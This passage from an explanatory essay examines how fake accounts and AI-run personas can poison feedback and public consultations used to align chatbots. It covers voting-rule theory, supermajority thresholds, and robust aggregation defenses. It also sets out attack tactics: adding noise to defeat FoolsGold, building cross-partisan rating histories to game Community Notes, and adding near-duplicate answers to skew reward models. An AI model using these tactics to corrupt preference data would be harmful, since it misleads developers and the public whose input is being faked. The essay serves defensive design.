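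Privacy makes credentials more valuable to an attacker, who could use the same 450 in ten attacks. At $30 each, that would lower the cost to $1,350 per attack. An organizer who caught these accounts could not warn the next organizer, because each account would have a new pseudonym there. Frequent checks would raise the cost again. If owners charged $2 for each selfie, a four-week campaign with weekly checks would cost $3,600 instead of $900, but honest participants would have to take the selfies too.

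None of this applies to a dishonest issuer, which can create credentials for itself at almost no cost.

### The dispute over requiring credentials

People often need anonymity to criticize a government or employer, and the US Supreme Court has called anonymous speech "an honorable tradition of advocacy and of dissent". Pseudonyms protect such speech only if people trust them, and few people can check the cryptography themselves. Someone on parole who feared that a credential could be traced might not comment on how a chatbot should discuss the police, and a consultation could lose such people without anyone noticing.

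Many privacy and civil liberties groups object to biometric systems in particular. Ohlhaver and colleagues argue that once a single global system determines who can vote or receive money, people have little choice about joining it, even if they think it is corrupt.

They would prefer many separate identity systems that reflect people's actual relationships, together with voting rules that favor proposals supported by groups that usually disagree. *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, by Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues, likewise reviews systems that don't rely on a central authority to verify everyone.

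These alternatives also have weaknesses. Adler and colleagues note that someone who belongs to several social circles could get a separate credential from each. Rules that reward agreement between groups can let a small fake group block a popular proposal, as Polis's scoring does. These rules work better when something else limits the number of accounts.

To avoid central control, Adler and colleagues propose having several issuers, each giving one credential per person. People could choose an issuer they trust, and no single issuer could exclude them. But if an organizer accepted three issuers with overlapping membership, one person could open three accounts, which is enough for the first attack in the table. An organizer could reduce this risk by choosing issuers that serve different places. Alternatively, issuers that rely on the same identity card could check whether someone had already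 used it.

Supporters also argue that without credentials, websites will resort to collecting identity documents or tracking their users. This is a good argument for using credentials in a consultation that would otherwise ask for a passport, but a weaker one for requiring them to use a thumbs-up button, which people can now use without proving anything.

An organizer could instead make credentials optional and publish the results for verified and unverified participants separately. If both groups favored the same rule, fake accounts probably didn't decide the result. If the groups disagreed, the cause might be fake accounts or different views among people without credentials, and the organizer would have to investigate before discarding anyone's vote.

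A small community can avoid most of these problems by issuing its own credentials. A few trusted members of the Second Life Project could meet each participant and give them one credential. Nobody would need a passport or an iris scan, and votes could remain anonymous even to the people who issued the credentials.

### What AI developers require now

No AI developer appears to require a personhood credential from people who rate answers or join a public consultation. The published accounts of Anthropic's and OpenAI's consultations mention no such requirement. The industry is familiar with the idea. *Personhood credentials*, two of whose lead writers worked at OpenAI, names public input on AI as a possible use.

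Most of World's recent customers and partners, including Tinder, Zoom and concert organizers, are in other fields. Singal (2026) reports in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* that the company launched tools for banks in October, including a way to verify AI agents.

Low coverage is probably the main obstacle for AI developers. If a chatbot company accepted ratings only from people with a World ID, it would lose nearly all its feedback in North America, and attackers would need far fewer accounts to outnumber the remaining raters. Credentials would be easier to introduce in a consultation with a few thousand participants, who already have to sign up and could choose among several kinds of proof.

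## Can the counting rule limit the damage when fakes get through?

People who rent out their credentials can pass an identity check, and a Sybil with enough real friends can pass a graph-based one. Once these accounts get through, the developer has to rely on the aggregation rule, the procedure that turns many people's inputs into one result. A good rule can stop a minority of Sybils from overturning what honest people clearly want, but it can do little if Sybils outnumber honest people.

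### Why a rule that counts people rewards extra accounts

*Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2007) identifies which voting rules are false-name-proof (extra accounts are useless), treat all options alike, and never leave anyone worse off for voting. At best, such a rule draws two options at random and picks one if every voter prefers it to the other. Otherwise, it flips a coin between them.

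Suppose 1,000 people vote on three draft rules for a chatbot, and all of them rank A above B and B above C. A wins whenever it is in the pair drawn, which happens two-thirds of the time. If one person reverses that ranking, the voters are no longer unanimous on any pair, and each draft wins a third of the time.

*On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) shows that if a rule is false-name-proof and voting never hurts anyone, the result can depend on which opinions people hold but not on how many people hold them. This is true even if attackers can only submit exact copies of their own vote. Suppose Ana submits a copy. Because the rule is false-name-proof, the copy can't improve the result for her. Because voting never hurts anyone, it can't worsen the result for a person with her preferences either. The result must therefore stay the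 same, however many copies she adds.

Rules that favor one option in advance can avoid the coin flip. Bonifacio and Fioravanti cite a proof about choosing a set of items when voters judge each item separately. The false-name-proof rules in that proof adopt an item either if at least one voter wants it or only if every voter does. If a community used the first rule for its constitution, any member could add a principle, and under the second, any member could block one. Extra accounts would give a member no more power, but only because one account would already be enough to add or block a principle.

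Wagman and Conitzer (2008) note in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* that these results assume extra votes are free. Charging for each account therefore helps, but only if the price exceeds what an extra vote is worth to the attacker.

A developer might use reputation scores to give trusted raters more weight, but these scores have a similar limit. Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric formula can fully prevent manipulation by fake accounts. An attacker can copy the whole network, and a symmetric formula must then score the copy of the most trusted account as highly as the original.

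A formula that starts from a trusted account isn't symmetric, but it may still give Sybils too much total weight. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) discusses scores based on maximum flow. No Sybil can score higher than the attacker's own account, but many can score as high. If that account scores 5, a thousand Sybils could have a combined weight of 5,000. SumUp avoids this because all the votes that cross an attack edge share its capacity.

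### Requiring a larger majority

Organizers can do better if they are willing to keep the status quo unless a proposal wins by a clear majority. In *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019) calculated how large that majority must be.

Let *s* be the Sybils' share of the votes. In the worst case for safety, every Sybil supports the proposal. If exactly half of the honest voters support it too, its share of all votes is

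$$s + \frac{1-s}{2} = \frac{1+s}{2}$$

If Sybils cast 20% of the votes, for example, any proposal that gets more than 60% must have the support of most honest voters. With a lower threshold, the Sybils could pass a proposal that most honest voters opposed.

Sybils can also try to block a proposal. If they all oppose it, it can get at most the honest share, 1 − *s*, so it can pass only if

$$1-s > \frac{1+s}{2}, \quad\text{which means}\quad s < \frac{1}{3}$$

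| Sybils' share of votes | Share of all votes needed | Honest support needed if all Sybils oppose |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 52.5% | 55% |
| 10% | 55% | 61% |
| 20% | 60% | 75% |
| 30% | 65% | 93% |
| One third or more | 67% or more | can't pass |

No threshold could have protected the UK vaping consultation, where bots sent 76% of the responses. Even a low estimate of *s* can block a proposal that most real people support. A developer that allowed for 4% Sybils would require more than 52% support, so a proposal that real people favored by 520 to 480 would fail even if no Sybil had voted.

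The rule also helps attackers who like the current policy, since they need fewer fake votes to block a change. In a consultation about a company's model, the company probably wrote that policy. The rule fits a release decision better, because a developer could keep the old model unless users preferred the new one by the required margin.

Low turnout makes the guarantee harder to achieve if the result must represent everyone affected. *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (Meir, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020) adds imaginary votes for the current policy. Suppose a community has 900 real members, of whom 700 vote, and 100 Sybils vote too. If the 200 absent members might all oppose a proposal, the organizer must add 300 votes against it. The proposal then needs more than 550 of the 800 votes cast, because 550 votes could include 100 from Sybils and only 450 from real members,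 which is half of the 900. If the absent members are a random group, adding 100 votes is enough, and the proposal needs more than 450.

In general, let σ be the Sybils' share of all accounts and μ the share belonging to honest people who don't vote. Meir and colleagues prove that a rule can be safe and still let honest voters make changes only if

$$3\sigma + 2\mu < 1$$

With random turnout, the condition is 3σ + μ < 1, so Sybils must cast less than a third of the votes. Without random turnout, no rule can meet the condition once half of the accounts belong to people who don't vote, even if there are no Sybils. A public consultation on a popular chatbot will reach far fewer than half of its users, so the organizers have a strong reason to choose participants at random.

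### Medians and other robust averages

For ratings on a scale, a developer can replace the average with a statistic that a few extreme values can't move far, such as the median (the middle value). Suppose five people rate an answer 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9 out of 10, and two Sybils each rate it 1. The average falls from 7.8 to 5.9, while the median falls only from 8 to 7. Six Sybils would outnumber the real raters and pull the median down to 1.

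In a yes-or-no vote, the median matches the majority, so it gives no extra protection. 41 Sybils could still reverse a vote of 520 to 480. Weighting raters by how often they agree with everyone else also fails when Sybils are the majority, because honest raters then lose weight for disagreeing and the attack becomes stronger.

*Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar, 2026) compared several of these defenses by simulating ten hospitals that trained a shared model to predict which patients would die in the hospital. In federated learning, each hospital trains the model on its own records and sends only the updated model to a server, which combines it with the others. The researchers then added fake hospitals. The study is only an analogy for preference data, because each participant submits thousands of numbers instead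 of a vote, and the model's predictions can be checked against which patients died, while preferences have no correct answers to check against.

The score is the probability that the model rates a random patient who died as higher risk than a random patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5, and the models scored about 0.87 to 0.89 without an attack. Except where noted, 10 of the 20 participants were fake.

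| Defense | Identical fake updates | Fake updates with added noise | Fakes trained on reversed outcomes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Median of the updates | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| Krum, which picks the update closest to its neighbors | below 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| FoolsGold, which discounts similar participants | 0.89 | 0.46 with only five fakes | 0.89 |
| Identity check | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The fakes in the last column most resemble poisoned feedback, because they trained on real records but taught the model the wrong answers. The median still scored 0.88 with five of these fakes, but with ten, the model rated most patients who died as safer than those who survived.

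The identity check kept out all the fakes, but it could not stop real hospitals from cheating. When the two largest reversed their own records, the score fell to 0.41. Adding the median brought it back to 0.89, because two hospitals out of ten are a small minority. A developer could likewise use proof of personhood to limit the number of Sybils and a robust statistic to limit the effect of rented accounts.

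### Discounting accounts that behave alike

FoolsGold was the only defense besides the identity check that withstood a majority of identical fakes. It gives little weight to participants whose updates have been too similar to one another over time. But when each fake added its own random noise, the fakes became less similar to one another than the honest hospitals were. FoolsGold then discounted the honest hospitals, and within 16 rounds of training the five fakes had all the weight.

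The attack defeated FoolsGold only when the fakes added enough noise. With less noise, FoolsGold still scored 0.89 against ten fakes, while the median failed. An attacker would therefore do best to find out which defense the developer uses. FoolsGold also withstood the fakes that trained on reversed outcomes, because their shared goal made their updates similar. Operators of AI-run personas could probably avoid this similarity by having each persona rate most answers as an ordinary user would and use only a few ratings for the target.

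Much of the harm from such a discount would fall on honest people who agree. Suppose a rule counts a group of *n* similar accounts as only √*n* votes. If 400 union members supported the same rule for the model, they would count as 20. If 48 Sybils behaved differently enough to seem unrelated, they would count as 48. Even a large majority could lose, because 900 people who voted alike would count as 30, and 100 people with scattered opinions could outvote them.

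Similar opinions are weak evidence that one operator runs several accounts, and language models can easily give fake personas different opinions. A developer should therefore use signs such as shared devices or payment details to decide which votes to discount, and ask the people affected to verify themselves before discounting their votes.

### Posing as the other side

Some rules reward agreement between people who usually disagree, which should make a one-sided crowd less powerful. Community Notes, a program on the social network X, applies this idea to notes that users write to correct or explain posts. Its main algorithm models the rating that user *u* gives note *n* as approximately

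$$\text{rating} \approx \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here μ is a general baseline, and *i*<sub>u</sub> measures how generous the rater is. The product *f*<sub>u</sub>*f*<sub>n</sub> is high when the rater's viewpoint matches the note's. The remaining term, *i*<sub>n</sub>, measures how helpful the note is to people regardless of viewpoint, and a note needs a high value to appear publicly.

Suppose four raters on the left find a note helpful and four on the right don't. In a simplified version of the model, the note's score is the average of the two sides' approval rates, or 50%. Adding four fake supporters on the left would not change the score. But if the four fakes had built up right-wing rating histories, their support would raise approval on the right from zero to 50%, and the note's score to 75%.

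*Gaming Consensus* (2026) tested this kind of attack on historical Community Notes data. An attacker could have pushed up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes over the threshold with fewer than ten ratings per note, using accounts placed across the range of viewpoints. The test covered the main algorithm, but the live system has other protections. X has since added a filter based on a sample of the population, which came out of this research.

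Before an attack, the fake accounts need a suitable rating history, which used to take some work to build. A language model could build one by rating hundreds of notes as a supporter of the other side would.

Attackers can also suppress notes, much as a fake group can block a statement in Polis. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) found that bad raters could reduce the number of notes published from a targeted group, because the filter meant to exclude unhelpful raters failed. A sudden fall in one group's published notes could reveal the attack. But the algorithm can misjudge a note's viewpoint, so the platform would need another way to tell which notes belonged to the group.

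### Square roots and split accounts

Quadratic funding also rewards broad support. *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018) proposes giving each project an amount equal to the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. A single donation of $100 produces $100 in total funding. If the donor splits it among 100 accounts that give $1 each, the project gets $10,000. The paper calls collusion and fraud the central vulnerabilities of the method.

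A funder can reduce the reward when the same accounts repeatedly support the same projects. But fake accounts could resemble donors with varied interests by donating to popular projects unrelated to their target. No published test appears to have measured how well such discounts withstand this tactic.

The evidence is better for quadratic voting, in which someone with 100 tokens gets ten votes instead of 100. The rule is meant to limit the power of the rich, but splitting the tokens among 100 accounts restores all 100 votes. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) examined 50 proposals from five organizations whose members vote with cryptocurrency. Under quadratic voting on Uniswap, one of the five, an attacker with many accounts could match all honest voting power with about $75,000 on average. The same money in one account would buy 0.38% of the votes needed. Under ordinary voting by tokens,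 matching the honest voters would cost about 4,000 times as much.

A chatbot company could make the same mistake when it tries to keep heavy users from dominating its feedback. If it weighted each account by the square root of its number of ratings, a real user with 400 ratings would count as 20, while 400 fake accounts with one rating each would together count as 400. The rule would be fair only if something else made accounts hard to get.

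### Copied answers

Someone can also add many copies of an answer to a dataset without running any fake accounts. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that near-duplicates can distort a standard reward model. When people compare every pair of answers equally often, the model ranks answers by their average win rate, so an answer's rank can depend on which other answers are in the dataset.

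Suppose 70% of people rank answer A first, B second and C third, while 30% rank B first, C second and A third. A wins 70% of its comparisons against both B and C. B wins 30% against A and 100% against C, an average of 65%, so A ranks first. Now someone adds a slightly reworded copy of C. A's average stays at 70%, but B's rises to 77%, so B ranks first even though 70% of people prefer A.

Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others. They prove that adding a near-copy then changes the learned rewards only slightly. In a small test with language models as the raters, copies affected their method much less than the standard one.

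This does not protect against copied voters, because the proof assumes that the comparisons reflect what the real population prefers, and Sybils break that assumption. Discounting copies is also safer for answers than for people. A reworded answer adds little information, but a second person with the same opinion should still count in a vote.

### Caps, delays, audits and rollback

Since no formula reliably separates fake personas from real people who agree, developers also need procedures that limit or reverse the harm. The simplest is to cap the number of ratings per account, but this does little unless each account is expensive to obtain.

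A developer can also wait before using ratings from new accounts, and discard the ratings from any accounts it catches in the meantime. If it detected 5% of an operator's remaining Sybils each week, about two-thirds would still be undetected after eight weeks, so the operator would need roughly 150 accounts to have 100 left. Waiting would delay honest newcomers' feedback, and it would not stop an operator who had opened accounts long before.

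Audits can estimate how many Sybils got in. Shahaf and colleagues suggest sampling voters at random and judging whether each is real, for example from a Facebook profile. AI-run personas can have convincing profiles, so an auditor would now need a stronger check, such as a meeting or a credential.

Suppose an organizer audits 200 of 1,000 participants and finds 20 Sybils. The true share of Sybils among all participants is probably no higher than about 14%, so the organizer could require a majority of 57%. But if another 40 of the 200 didn't respond to the audit, the share in the sample could be anywhere from 10% to 30%, and the safe threshold from 55% to 65%.

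Choosing the sample after voting closes also makes a fake crowd harder to prepare. If 40 of the 1,000 participants were Sybils, a random audit of 50 would have an 88% chance of including at least one. Auditors should check people's identity and ask how they voted, because someone who rented out an account, like many of Idena's participants, might not know how it was used to vote.

The organizer could instead count only the votes of people who passed the audit. They would then not need to estimate the number of Sybils, but a small sample can't settle a close question. With 200 verified people, the margin of error is about seven percentage points. Reducing it to two points would take about 2,400 people.

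*A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* recommends auditing small groups that attract large sums and imposing penalties much larger than the fraud, because many cheats will escape detection. A consultation could also audit the groups whose votes decided the result, but it usually has no deposit to confiscate as a penalty. Excluding an account is a weak penalty unless a replacement is expensive.

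If an audit finds Sybils after training, the developer needs a record of which ratings they supplied and an earlier version of the model to return to. It can keep this record without names by storing each rating with the rater's pseudonym from a personhood credential. Before a release, it could train small reward models with and without the ratings from each suspicious group of accounts. If including a group's ratings changed which answers scored highest on a subject, the developer could leave out that group's ratings on the subject until auditors had checked the accounts.
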